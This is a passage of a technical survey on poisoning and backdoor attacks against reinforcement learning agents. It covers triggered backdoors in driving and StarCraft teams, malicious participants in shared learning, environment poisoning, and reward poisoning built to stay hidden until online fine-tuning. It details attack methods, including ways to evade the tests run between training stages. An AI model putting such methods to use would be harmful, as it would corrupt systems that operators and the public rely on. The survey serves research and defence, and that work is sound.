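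The attacker uses temporal logic, a formal language, to specify where each car must be and when. Simple driving programs produce candidate manoeuvres, and a score measures how closely each one matches this description. The attacker keeps changing the cars' starting positions and speeds until a manoeuvre meets the description. In the poisoned records, the victim sees the manoeuvre, suddenly turns left and receives a false reward for turning.

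Poisoned trajectories make up 10% of the data. The attacker adds an equal number of decoys, in which the other cars make a manoeuvre similar to the trigger and the victim drives correctly. The full attack thus requires about twice as much planted data as the poisoned trajectories alone. Without the decoys, the victim also failed when it saw a manoeuvre similar to the trigger. For the simplest trigger on the easiest route, the decoys cut the rate of these failures from 100% to zero.

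On the easiest route, a car trained on clean data scored 388 and always reached its destination. The poisoned cars had the following average results over 100 trips.

| Manoeuvre by the other cars | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | Failed trips with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass at the same time | 368 | 8 | 100% |
| One passes, the other overtakes | 360 | 15 | 100% |
| One brakes, the other overtakes | 385 | 131 | 90% |

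Manoeuvres that need more coordination were harder to plant, and triggers with more vehicles worked less well at the same poisoning rate. The attack's effect also depended on the learning algorithm. On the hardest route, the trigger made a car trained only to copy recorded actions stray further from a clean car's path and cut its score from 219 to 193. But the car failed no more often with the trigger (31% of trips) than without it (35%).

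Poisoning has the same effect on online and offline learners only if the share of poisoned data stays the same. Chen and colleagues argue that the effect is the same because both train on poisoned data, but an online learner that swerved when it saw the trigger would crash and receive a real penalty. The attacker would have to keep falsifying the learner's rewards to offset this correction, which an offline learner never receives.

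### One compromised member of a team

In a cooperative team, each agent learns to rely on what its teammates do. An attacker can exploit that reliance by compromising only one member. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a simulated battle between a team of learned agents and enemy units in the computer game StarCraft. The attacker controls one enemy unit, and a short series of its movements near the compromised agent activates that agent's backdoor.

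The attacker might be a user who contributes one agent to the team, or a contractor who trains it. It starts with a fully trained team and retrains only its own agent by live play in a simulator, while the others stay frozen. The trigger appears in 5% of training episodes, or 2% on one of the maps. For the next 20 or 40 steps, the attacker replaces the agent's normal reward with

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r_t^{FS} + \lambda\, r_t^{AD}.$$

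The first term is higher when the teammates' next observations are closer to those that followed the team's lowest-reward move in earlier recorded play. The second counts the teammates whose next action differs from the one they would have chosen if the compromised agent had behaved normally. To measure this, the attacker runs the normal move, rewinds the simulator and runs the harmful one. Fang and colleagues give both terms equal weight.

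The table shows how often the teams won, for two of the three learning algorithms tested.

| Team and algorithm | Clean team | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents, VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8 agents, MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 5 agents, VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| 5 agents, MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |
| 3 agents, VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
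| 3 agents, MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |

The eight-agent results are the most telling because a team of eight loses only an eighth of its strength if one member merely stops fighting, compared with a third for a team of three, so the missing fighter explains less of the defeat. Recordings of the battles show that the compromised agent leaves the fight but stays within its teammates' sight, and some of them move into bad positions in response. The rest stop concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time, and the whole team dies.

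The teammates' policies are not poisoned, but they fail because they respond to the compromised agent as they were trained to and can't learn to respond differently. If they kept learning, they might learn to ignore that agent, although a backdoor that is rarely triggered would give them few chances to do so. Besides taking part in the game, the attacker must supply the compromised agent's finished policy and have a simulator it can rewind.

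### Learners that exchange what they learn

Some agents share what they learn as well as an environment. In federated reinforcement learning, each participant trains on its own experience and sends an update to a server, which averages the updates into a common policy. In consensus-based learning, agents repeatedly average their value estimates with those of their neighbours, without a server. A malicious participant can poison either system by sending false updates or estimates, without doing anything unusual in the environment.

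The arithmetic of averaging shows how much one participant can do. The figures here are calculations for idealised systems, and experiments with neural networks could give different results. Suppose ten participants send updates to a server, and the nine honest ones each raise the estimated value of an action by 0.1. If the attacker sends −1.9, the average is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.1 - 1.9}{10} = -0.1,$$

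so the shared estimate moves just as far in the wrong direction. If the server accepts updates of any size, an attacker who can predict the honest updates can produce any average it likes. A limit of 0.1 on each update would leave the average at 0.08, and the attacker could only slow the learning down.

In consensus-based learning, one participant can prevail even without sending extreme values. Suppose ten agents all average with one another. The honest agents' own experience supports a value of $v$, but the attacker always reports $c$ and ignores everyone else. If the honest agents give their own experience a weight of $\beta$ in each round, their shared estimate $x$ changes as follows:

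$$x_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,(0.9\,x_t + 0.1\,c) + \beta v .$$

It settles at

$$x^* = \frac{0.1\,(1-\beta)\,c + \beta v}{0.1 + 0.9\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the honest agents end up 47% of the way from the true value to the attacker's, and with $\beta = 0.01$, 91% of the way. Learning algorithms often reduce this weight over time so that estimates settle down, which here lets a single stubborn agent gradually pull the honest agents' estimates to its own value. Having nine honest agents doesn't prevent this, because they keep adjusting their estimates toward those of other agents while the attacker never changes its own.

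The attacker sends its false numbers during training, even if every participant learns from a fixed log. It can watch the shared estimate after each exchange and adjust its next message, so it can adaptively attack learners that are otherwise offline. If the attacker leaves while the others continue, their error is multiplied by $1-\beta$ each round. With $\beta = 0.01$, half of the error remains after 69 rounds. If training ends when the attacker leaves, all of the error remains.

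## Distribution shift, accidental and deliberate

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. It can lead agents to learn the wrong behaviour even when every reward is genuine and every participant is honest. An attacker can also cause it deliberately by changing the environment or choosing which records a learner sees.

Suppose two warehouse robots learn from a log to move shelves together. After training, they may reach new states, such as an aisle that the logged robots never entered. They may take a new joint action in a familiar aisle, for example by both turning left at once when the log only shows each robot doing so separately. One robot's partner may also behave differently from the partner in the log.

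A change in a partner's behaviour looks to the other robot like a change in the environment. From agent $i$'s point of view, the probability of reaching state $s'$ is

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

If the others' policies $\pi_{-i}$ change, $P_i$ usually changes too, even though the rules of the environment, $P$, stay the same. Suppose robot 1's push moves a shelf only if robot 2 pulls, and robot 2 pulls in 90% of the logged cases. If robot 1 sees only its own actions, it estimates that pushing works 90% of the time, but the true rate drops to 20% if the newly trained robot 2 pulls only 20% of the time. *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this transition bias and notes that earlier offline methods, which concentrate on unseen actions, do not address it.

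### Overestimated values for unseen actions

Offline learners often estimate Q-values with a neural network, which gives a value to every action, including those missing from the log. The learner typically uses the highest Q-value in the next state to estimate the value of the action that led there. Suppose four unseen actions in that next state are each worth 0.5, and the network's estimates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The estimates are right on average, but the learner uses 0.8. It therefore overestimates the earlier action too, and the learned policy steers toward the unseen action with the inflated value.

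*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the bad guesses extrapolation error and shows how much they hurt performance. In one experiment, two agents trained on identical data, and the agent that had not chosen the actions in the data performed far worse than the one that had. When the data came from an expert, the learner soon began to take actions the expert would not have.

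An online learner makes the same bad guesses, but when it overestimates an action's value, it tries the action and collects data that correct the estimate, as *For SALE* (2023) explains. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), online learning can be unsafe because the learner explores, while offline learning can be unsafe because the learner can't check its extrapolations.

Adding agents makes the problem worse. If a log has 1,000 records of a state, it contains at most 1,000 different joint actions for that state. With ten actions each, two agents have 100 joint actions, and the log could include them all. Four agents have 10,000, so at least 90% are missing. Six agents have 1,000,000, so at least 99.9% are missing.

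Yang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Believe What You See*, work out how far errors about unseen actions can spread to seen ones. Let $\varepsilon_u$ be the largest one-step error for an unseen action and $\varepsilon_s$ the largest resulting error in the Q-value of a seen one. In an environment without randomness,

$$\varepsilon_s \le \frac{\gamma\, P_{su}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma P_{ss})}\,\varepsilon_u ,$$

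where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $P_{su}$ is the highest probability, over all the seen actions, that the learned policy follows one with an unseen action, and $P_{ss}$ is the highest probability that it follows one with another seen action. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the policy always has a 1% chance of picking an unseen action next, the error in seen actions is at most 0.83 times $\varepsilon_u$. At 10%, the limit is 4.7 times $\varepsilon_u$.

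Yang and colleagues tested this in a toy task with two states and 32 recorded runs. BCQ's Q-values diverged with four agents, although this offline algorithm is designed to choose only actions similar to those in its data. The estimates from their own algorithm, ICQ, stayed close to the true values with both two and four agents. ICQ estimates future value only from recorded next actions, giving more weight to those with higher Q-values. This keeps its estimates stable, but it learns nothing about the value of unrecorded joint actions.

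Another remedy, described in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to deliberately underestimate the value of actions missing from the data. With many agents, though, almost every joint action is missing. According to *B3C* (2025), a simple version of this remedy then penalises them so heavily that performance falls.

### Why a log of equilibrium play is not enough

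Learners in a game need unilateral coverage, meaning records of the equilibrium and of each player's deviations from it, though a cautious single agent may do well enough by avoiding unseen actions. Cui and Du (2022) propose this condition in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* and prove that it is sufficient for two-player zero-sum games and that no weaker condition is.

The proof uses the following one-step game, in which player 2 pays player 1 the amount shown. The log contains any number of records of three of the four joint actions and none of the fourth.

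| | Player 2 chooses action 1 | Player 2 chooses action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses action 1** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Player 1 chooses action 2** | not in the log | 0.75 |

If the missing payment is 0, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose action 1. Player 1 would get 0 instead of 0.25 by switching, and player 2 would pay 0.5 instead of 0.25. If the missing payment is 1, the only equilibrium is for both to choose action 2. The log contains both of these joint actions, but more records of the same three joint actions will never show which one is the equilibrium. The best compromise is for each player to choose by tossing a coin, in which case the players' possible gains from deviating add up to 0.25 in either game.

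*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result for zero-sum games in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. The learner needs low relative uncertainty, meaning that the data must allow accurate estimates of the values of joint actions in which at least one player follows the equilibrium. It doesn't need a record of every deviation, because records of one joint action also help estimate the values of others with similar features.

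Their algorithm is pessimistic on behalf of both players. It solves the game once with low estimates of the payments and takes player 1's policy from that solution, then solves it again with high estimates and takes player 2's policy. If payments in the table can range from 0 to 1, the low version fills the gap with 0, so player 1 chooses action 1. The high version fills it with 1, so player 2 chooses action 2. Both players have limited their worst case, but the result, a payment of 0.5, is not an equilibrium in either version of the game. (This application to Cui and Du's game is an illustration and does not appear in either paper.)

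### Agents that respond to old teammates

Cooperating agents can fail even when the log covers every joint action. In *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024) trace this failure to a common training method they call best response under data, in which each agent adjusts its policy to suit its teammates' logged actions. Adjusting to the teammates' current policies instead would bring back the problem of unseen joint actions, and earlier researchers found that it works poorly offline.

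The simplest of their examples has two agents who each choose a number, $x$ and $y$, and both receive the reward $xy$. The agents know this formula, so they have no rewards to misjudge. To raise the reward, agent $x$ should move in the direction of $y$'s sign, and agent $y$ in the direction of $x$'s. Suppose both policies currently choose 0.5, each agent's logged actions average −0.4, and the step size is 0.5. Offline, each agent responds to its teammate's logged average:

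$$x_{\text{new}} = y_{\text{new}} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 0.3,$$

and the reward falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Online, each responds to its teammate's current action:

$$x_{\text{new}} = y_{\text{new}} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75,$$

and the reward rises to about 0.56. These numbers, and those in the table below, are illustrations of the method and do not appear in any of the papers.

The offline agents recover in this case because the two logged averages have the same sign. Both policies keep falling through zero until they are negative, which earns as much reward as both being positive. The agents never recover if the averages have opposite signs. The table shows the reward when actions must stay between −1 and 1.

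| Updates | Online | Offline, both logged averages −0.4 | Offline, averages 0.4 for $x$ and −0.4 for $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Very small averages can have the same effect. Tilbury and colleagues generated a log of random actions spread evenly between −1 and 1, in which $x$ happened to average −0.02 and $y$ 0.04. Training moved towards low rewards from all three starting policies they tried. In logs of purely random play, the two averages have opposite signs about half the time, so whether training succeeds in this game depends on chance.

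An attacker could exploit this in a log of 1,000 records where $y$ averages 0.02 by lowering $y$'s recorded actions by a total of just over 20, which would reverse the direction in which agent $x$ learns. Tilbury and colleagues studied only data that no one had tampered with, so it is unknown how well such an attack would work on larger systems.

In another game, the agents have to choose the same number, and each learns to choose the other's logged average. If the averages are 0.2 for $x$ and 0.6 for $y$, then $x$ learns to choose 0.6 and $y$ learns to choose 0.2, so their choices still differ.

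More varied data can also lower the reward. In a third game, the reward is highest when both agents choose about 0.61 or both choose −0.61. If every logged action is 0.61, the agents learn to choose 0.61. If the logged actions have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5, Tilbury and colleagues' formula gives an action of 0.44, and the reward falls from 0.56 to 0.43.

Online learners can still suffer some distribution shift, since many of them store past experience and reuse it. When Tilbury and colleagues enlarged this store in the $xy$ game, the agents took a less direct route because more of their data reflected outdated behaviour. They still reached high rewards because new experience kept arriving.

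### Imitating live feedback with CODA

Tilbury and colleagues' remedy is to train more often on records that resemble what the agents would do now. Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, go further and generate new records to match. Their method uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples:

1. The diffusion model trains on the logged sequences of observations, joint actions and rewards.
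2. It generates new sequences, nudging the actions towards those that the agents' current policies would choose.
3. The agents train on the generated sequences, which the method can mix with real ones.
4. The model generates fresh sequences for the updated policies, and the cycle repeats.

The chance of generating a sequence $\tau$ is roughly proportional to

$$p_{\text{log}}(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\Big),$$

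where $p_{\text{log}}(\tau)$ is how likely the sequence is in the log, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the current policies would choose joint action $a_t$ given the observations $o_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the nudge. If $\lambda$ is zero, the model just imitates the log. The first factor discourages sequences unlike anything recorded.

In the $xy$ game and the game with two peaks, CODA led the agents to the best joint action. Ordinary offline training failed in both, although the log for the $xy$ game covered the whole range of actions. Generating data without the nudge failed too. Favouring high-reward data failed in the game with two peaks, and it seemed to work in the $xy$ game only because one agent got stuck at the edge of the allowed range.

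The results on simulated robots are mixed. On a running robot controlled by two agents, Hedman and colleagues report the strongest gains for logs of replayed training data and of good play. With good play, however, all three methods they compared scored about 7,200, with differences no larger than the uncertainty in each score. With logs of medium or poor play, CODA did no better than generating data without the nudge. Hedman and colleagues suggest that as the agents improve, they favor actions that a log of weak play doesn't contain.

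CODA also can't replace live feedback as a check on the data. The generated sequences follow the agents' changing policies, but the model learns about rewards and transitions only from the log. If an attacker has falsified rewards in the log, the model will probably learn and reproduce them. Hedman and colleagues did not test this.

### What live feedback corrects and what it misses

Online agents can coordinate because each agent's new behaviour appears in its teammates' next data. The agents therefore also keep changing one another's environment. Cui and Du note that performance can fall if all agents simultaneously improve their own policies against the others' current policies.

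Suppose that in the $xy$ game, agent $x$ still wants the product to be high but agent $y$ now wants it to be low. The equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Starting from 0.5 each, with the same step size as before, $x$ moves to 0.75 and $y$ to 0.25, which is further from the equilibrium. If there is no limit on the actions, each update multiplies the distance by about 1.12, so it nearly doubles after six updates. The feedback is accurate every time, but it is based on an action the opponent has since changed. No-regret learners do better in such games, because their average play still approaches an equilibrium.

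Agents also notice some changes late or not at all. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) tested single agents in simulated environments that changed after the agents had learned them. In one, a yellow key opened a door for the first 5 million steps, then only a blue key did. The agents could not observe this change directly and had to discover it by acting. Performance often dropped sharply and then recovered, though not always to its earlier level.

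An agent discovers a change only if its current behaviour exposes it to that change. In another of Balloch's environments, dangerous lava became safe to cross, which opened a shortcut. Some agents found it, but others never did because they had learned to avoid lava. Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, never found the shortcut in a version of this test, but it adapted fully when safe lava became harmful. An agent will usually notice when a familiar route gets worse, but it may never notice an improvement elsewhere. For example, an agent that has ten actions and acts at random 1% of the time tries each neglected action only about once in 1,000 visits to a state.

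Agents can also forget things they will need again. If an agent updates an estimate with a learning rate of 0.1, each update reduces the influence of all earlier evidence by 10%. After 44 updates, the old evidence counts for less than 1% of the estimate, and the agent has to relearn what that evidence showed if the old conditions return. Neural networks can forget even situations that haven't changed, because they use the same weights for many situations. Storing old experience for longer helps, but brings back the problem of outdated teammates. Switching from offline to online learning can also temporarily reduce performance.

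Adapting to a change isn't always good, either. If an attacker caused it, the agent may be learning exactly what the attacker wants.

### Poisoning the environment

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who changes an environment's rewards or transition probabilities to make a single agent adopt a target policy. Changing the transitions can be more natural than changing the rewards. In stock management, for instance, supply and demand determine how stock levels change, so someone who can influence the market can influence the transitions.

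The paper analyses two kinds of victim. The offline victim plans with a complete model of the environment, which the attacker has already altered. The online victim is a no-regret learner that doesn't know the environment and receives altered feedback as it acts.

| | Offline planner | Online learner |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Once, before planning | At every step where a change is needed |
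| Usual measure of cost | Largest change to any part of the model | Total change over time, divided by the number of steps |
| Attack with the lowest cost | Often changes what happens when the agent follows the target | Changes only what happens when the agent departs from it |

An attack can be small by the offline measure and large by the online one, or the reverse. Suppose that in a single state the target action has a reward of 0.5, the alternative has a reward of 0.7, and the attacker wants the target to be ahead by 0.2. The attacker can raise the target's reward by 0.2 and lower the alternative's by 0.2, or leave the target's reward alone and lower the alternative's by 0.4. Offline, where the measure is the largest change, the first attack is half as large as the second. But if an online learner departs from the target in 100 of 10,000 steps, the first attack requires a total change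 of 2,000 and the second only 40. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

As with attacks through a peer, Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker only needs to check policies that differ from the target in one state. With 100 states and two actions, that is 100 policies instead of more than $10^{30}$. If the attacker changes only the rewards for departing from the target, the smallest sufficient cut for action $a$ in state $s$ is

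$$\chi(s,a) = \left[\frac{\rho' - \rho^\dagger + \epsilon}{\mu'(s)}\right]_+ .$$

Here $\rho^\dagger$ is the average reward per step under the target policy, $\rho'$ is the average if the agent takes $a$ in state $s$ but otherwise follows the target, $\mu'(s)$ is the share of time this altered policy spends in $s$, and $\epsilon$ is the margin. If the altered policy would raise the average reward by 0.1 and spend a quarter of its time in $s$, then with a margin of 0.1 the cut is $(0.1 + 0.1)/0.25 = 0.8$. The attacker must make a larger cut in states the agent rarely visits, because a cut there has less effect on the average.

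Reward attacks are always possible in this model because it places no limit on how far the attacker can change the rewards. Liu and Lai's reward attacks, by contrast, can fail because they have to keep average rewards within the original range. In a transition attack, the attacker can make departures unattractive by sending the agent to a bad state more often, but this doesn't work if all states are about equally good.

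Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks in an environment with four states in a chain, where the target policy was always to move right. Against the offline planner, reward attacks succeeded for every margin tested, up to 1, while transition attacks were impossible for margins above 0.85. Attacks that left the target policy's rewards and transitions unchanged succeeded against an online learner, and their average cost per step shrank over time. The attacks designed to minimise the offline cost also worked online, but their total cost grew in proportion to the number of steps.

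*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an extended version, lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together, which takes less effort than changing only one of them. The paper also covers learners that discount future rewards, including Q-learning. Changing transitions is worthwhile when a good next state is worth much more than a bad one, because shifting a little probability between them then has more effect than a reward change requiring the same effort.

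These results are limited to a single learner and an attacker who knows the whole environment. The offline victim also has a complete model, so it never has to guess about missing data, although Rakhsha and colleagues say their results carry over to learners that estimate the model from a log.

### Missing records and changed conditions

An attacker can also harm an offline learner just by deleting genuine records from the log. In Cui and Du's game, suppose the true payment for player 1's action 2 against player 2's action 1 is 1, and the log originally contains all four joint actions. In equilibrium, both players choose action 2, and player 1 gets 0.75. An attacker who wants to help player 2 deletes every record in which player 1 chose action 2 and player 2 chose action 1. Zhong and colleagues' algorithm then leads player 1 to choose action 1, and player 1 gets only 0.5.

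The attacker may not have to delete much, because a log that comes mostly from equilibrium play may have only a few dozen records of each deviation. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, consider an adversary that can replace a fixed share of the records. If it can replace 1% of a 10,000-record log, it could remove all trace of any one joint action that has up to 100 records. Nika and colleagues point out that good coverage in the original data therefore doesn't ensure good coverage in the data the learner receives, and this affects the guarantees possible for a robust learner.

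Deleting records gives an attacker less precise control than falsifying rewards, because the result depends on how the learner fills in the missing data, and a neural network's estimates could favour either player. Deletion can also remove joint actions that the attacker would need for a reward attack that is guaranteed to succeed. The closest experimental evidence comes from the attack that collapses a log's coverage by altering rare sequences, but it targets a single learner and changes records instead of removing them. These studies do not test how well deletion works against several neural-network learners.

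An attacker who can't reach the training data can wait until the agents are in use and then change the conditions they face. It might block a road so that a fleet of vehicles has to take routes that barely appear in its log. An attacker with a copy of the log can look up which routes have the least data. A fleet that has stopped learning can't recover until someone retrains it or the road reopens, but one that learns online can adapt to the change. The attacker can then change the conditions again as soon as the fleet recovers. If recovery takes 1,000 trips and the attacker makes a new change every 1,000 trips, the fleet spends all its time recovering.

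There is little direct evidence on how well this would work. Balloch's environments changed once, and no adversary chose the change to maximize harm. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker does choose its changes, but to teach an agent a target policy during training, not to disrupt one that is already trained. Both studies used single agents. A team might recover more slowly, since each member would have to adapt to its teammates' new behaviour as well as to the blocked road, but neither study measured this.

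## Poisoned logs followed by online fine-tuning

Many control agents learn first from a log and then from live feedback, a sequence called offline-to-online learning. Training on the log gives an agent a usable policy before it acts in the real world. But as *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the quality of the dataset limits how good that policy can be, so developers fine-tune it with live interaction. An attacker with access only to the log can exploit this sequence by poisoning the log so that the damage appears once live training starts.

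### What happens at the handover

Most of these agents have two neural networks. One holds the policy, and the other, called the critic, estimates Q-values and so determines which actions the policy comes to favour. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common algorithm for the offline stage, trains the critic with an extra penalty,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)],$$

where $\mu$ draws actions from the current policy or at random and $D$ draws them from the log. The penalty lowers the Q-values of actions that the log lacks and raises those of recorded ones, which counters the usual overestimation of unseen actions.

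This caution can backfire when live training begins. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a "downward spiral" in the Q-values. Suppose a live action earns no immediate reward but leads to an unfamiliar state whose true value is 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action is worth 9. If the cautious critic values the state at only 2, it learns that the action is worth 1.8. That estimate then lowers the estimated values of the actions leading up to it, and the policy drifts away from behaviour that worked.

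Zhou and colleagues call a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning "unlearning" if the agent can still recover, and "forgetting" if the drop destroys so much of the pre-training that recovery is nearly impossible. In a simulated kitchen task, they discarded the log when fine-tuning began. The success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL, which calibrates its Q-values in preparation for fine-tuning, dropped and recovered but barely surpassed its pre-trained performance. All three worked as intended when they kept training on the log.

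*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) found that many offline-to-online algorithms either get worse early in fine-tuning or learn very slowly.

### What to keep from the offline stage

Keeping the log stabilises the critic but also slows later learning. In three environments, Zhou and colleagues found that Cal-QL, which was pre-trained and kept the log, learned more slowly than an online algorithm that started from scratch with the log mixed into its data. Their own method discards the log after pre-training. The pre-trained policy acts unchanged for a 5,000-step warm-up, and an ordinary online algorithm then trains on those records and on new ones. On a real robot arm inserting a peg, this method raised the success rate from 13 in 20 to 20 in 20 after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up.

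Keeping the log is sometimes better than discarding it. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the pre-trained policy's return with the average return in the log, then preserving whichever of the two, policy or log, has the higher return during fine-tuning. They tested this rule in 63 settings.

| Before fine-tuning | Settings | Rule was right |
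|---|---|---|
| Policy better than the log | 32 | 24 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 |
| Log better than the policy | 23 | 19 |

Only three results were the opposite of what the rule predicted. The rule is a useful guide when one source is clearly better, but it is of little use when the sources are close.

The pre-trained critic may not be worth keeping either. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) compared pre-trained and randomly initialised critics on six robot manipulation tasks, starting from the same pre-trained policy. Pre-training the critic helped little and sometimes hurt. They attribute this to the critic learning the value of actions under the old policy, while fine-tuning requires their value under the better policy it is meant to produce. However, Zhou and colleagues found that a pre-trained critic helped in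 maze tasks, possibly because the maze logs cover a wider range of behaviour.

In *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) keep the old critic but add a second one, which they train on the log and on fresh records before fine-tuning begins. They report an average improvement of 30%.

These studies are about performance, but the same choices also determine how much a poisoned log affects the agent after online training begins. If the operators keep the log, the agent continues to train on its false records. If they keep only the policy and the critic, any false Q-values remain until training on live data corrects them. Keeping only the policy removes both problems, but any bad behaviour it has already learned remains. Li and colleagues' rule could mislead operators, because an attacker who raises rewards in the log makes it look more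 worth keeping.

### An attack that waits for live training

Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, designed an attack for the switch from offline training to online fine-tuning. The attacker changes rewards in the log but can't see the victim's networks or interfere with live training. It wants the policy to perform well when offline training ends, so that the operators approve it for fine-tuning. After that, it wants performance to fall as far as possible and stay low for as long as possible. The details and figures below come from the manuscript version, *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*.

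Yu and colleagues explain the idea with a bandit, a one-step problem in which a single learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. It has 11 actions, numbered −5 to 5, and the middle ones are best. The log contains only actions −1, 0 and 1. A conservative learner estimates the rewards of these three well and underestimates the rest. If an attacker could raise every estimate by the same amount, the learner would still prefer the same action, but it would no longer underestimate the actions missing from the log. This table uses invented numbers to show what happens next.

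| | Action 0 (in the log) | Action 4 (not in the log) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 8 | 2 |
| Estimate after training on a clean log | 8 | 1 |
| Estimate after training on a poisoned log | 16 | 9 |
| Estimate after many live tries of action 0 | 8 | 9 |

The poisoned learner starts live training with action 0, as a clean learner would. The rewards are now genuine, so its estimate for action 0 falls towards 8. This makes action 4 look better, and the learner switches to it, although it is worth only 2. The learner soon corrects its estimate for action 4, but it still overestimates other unfamiliar actions, and a robot with continuous controls has a vast number of them.

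### Choosing which rewards to change

A real attacker can't set the estimates directly, so it has to find reward changes that will lead the victim's training to produce them. This is a two-level optimisation, in which the inner problem is the victim's offline training and the outer problem is the attacker's choice of changes. Let $\delta$ be the changes and $\psi^*(\delta)$ the critic that results from training on the altered log. The attacker solves

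$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_r}\big[Q_{\psi^*(\delta)}(s,a)\big] - \beta\, J\big(\psi^*(\delta)\big),$$

subject to limits on the average and the largest change. $D_r$ pairs recorded states with random actions, so the first term rewards the attacker for inflating the values of actions that the log may not contain. $J$ is the ordinary CQL training loss, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Keeping this loss low is meant to keep the offline policy as good as one trained on clean data.

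Wu and colleagues' attacker could find the cheapest edit with a linear program. Here the critic depends on the rewards through the training of a neural network, so the attacker has to search step by step:

1. It picks a random share of the transitions, 2% in the robot tasks.
2. It trains its own stand-in for the victim for a few steps on the log, including the current reward changes.
3. It estimates how a small further change to each selected reward would alter the stand-in's trained critic. The implicit function theorem lets it approximate this without retraining from the beginning for every possible change.
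4. It adjusts the rewards in the direction that improves its objective, then repeats steps 2 to 4.

The final rewards go into the log, and the real victim trains on it with a different random starting point.

### Results in four environments

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and on three simulated robots. On Frozen Lake, the attacker could change every reward, by 0.1 on average. On the robots, the attacker could change the rewards of 2% of transitions, by 4 on average and 5 at most. The comparison attack adds the same amount to every selected reward. All results are averages over five runs.

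| Environment | Return before the drop | Lowest return under the attack | Return under the comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.65 | 0.3 | Stayed above 0.45 |
| Hopper | 3,000 | 2,600 | Almost no drop |
| Walker2D | 3,800 | 2,500 | Between 3,200 and 4,000 |

The attack also reduced performance on the third robot, HalfCheetah, where the comparison attack was nearly harmless. On Frozen Lake, the attack pushed the return below 0.35 even with an average change of only 0.02. In all four environments, poisoned and clean agents performed similarly during offline training.

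The evidence that the attack stays hidden until fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence that it does severe damage. The return fell by only 13% on Hopper and by about a third on Walker2D. The poison may not account for the whole Walker2D drop, because even agents trained on clean data had returns that fluctuated between 3,200 and 4,000. An attacker with access to the victim's own networks, rather than a stand-in for them, did more damage, cutting the Hopper return to 2,000.

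The victim eventually recovers if it gets enough clean interaction. Yu and colleagues accept this, so their attacker aims for a deep and long initial drop in performance. In their experiments, the poisoned log stays in the training data after online fine-tuning begins, so the false rewards keep influencing the critic, but their share shrinks as clean records arrive. A temporary drop only wastes time in a simulator, but a car or a medical system could do permanent harm before it recovers.

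### Why a test between the stages misses it

Operators would normally test the pre-trained policy before letting it learn live. This test measures how well the policy acts, and the policy chooses the action with the highest Q-value, regardless of how high that value is. In the bandit example, estimates of 16 and 9 lead to the same choice as estimates of 8 and 1.

A better check would compare the critic's predictions with the rewards the policy receives. In the bandit, the critic predicts 16 and the learner receives 8. Overestimates this large are suspicious in a critic trained to give conservative estimates. The check needs some live interaction, but the policy is still good at this point. The warm-up phase in Zhou and colleagues' method already collects suitable records.

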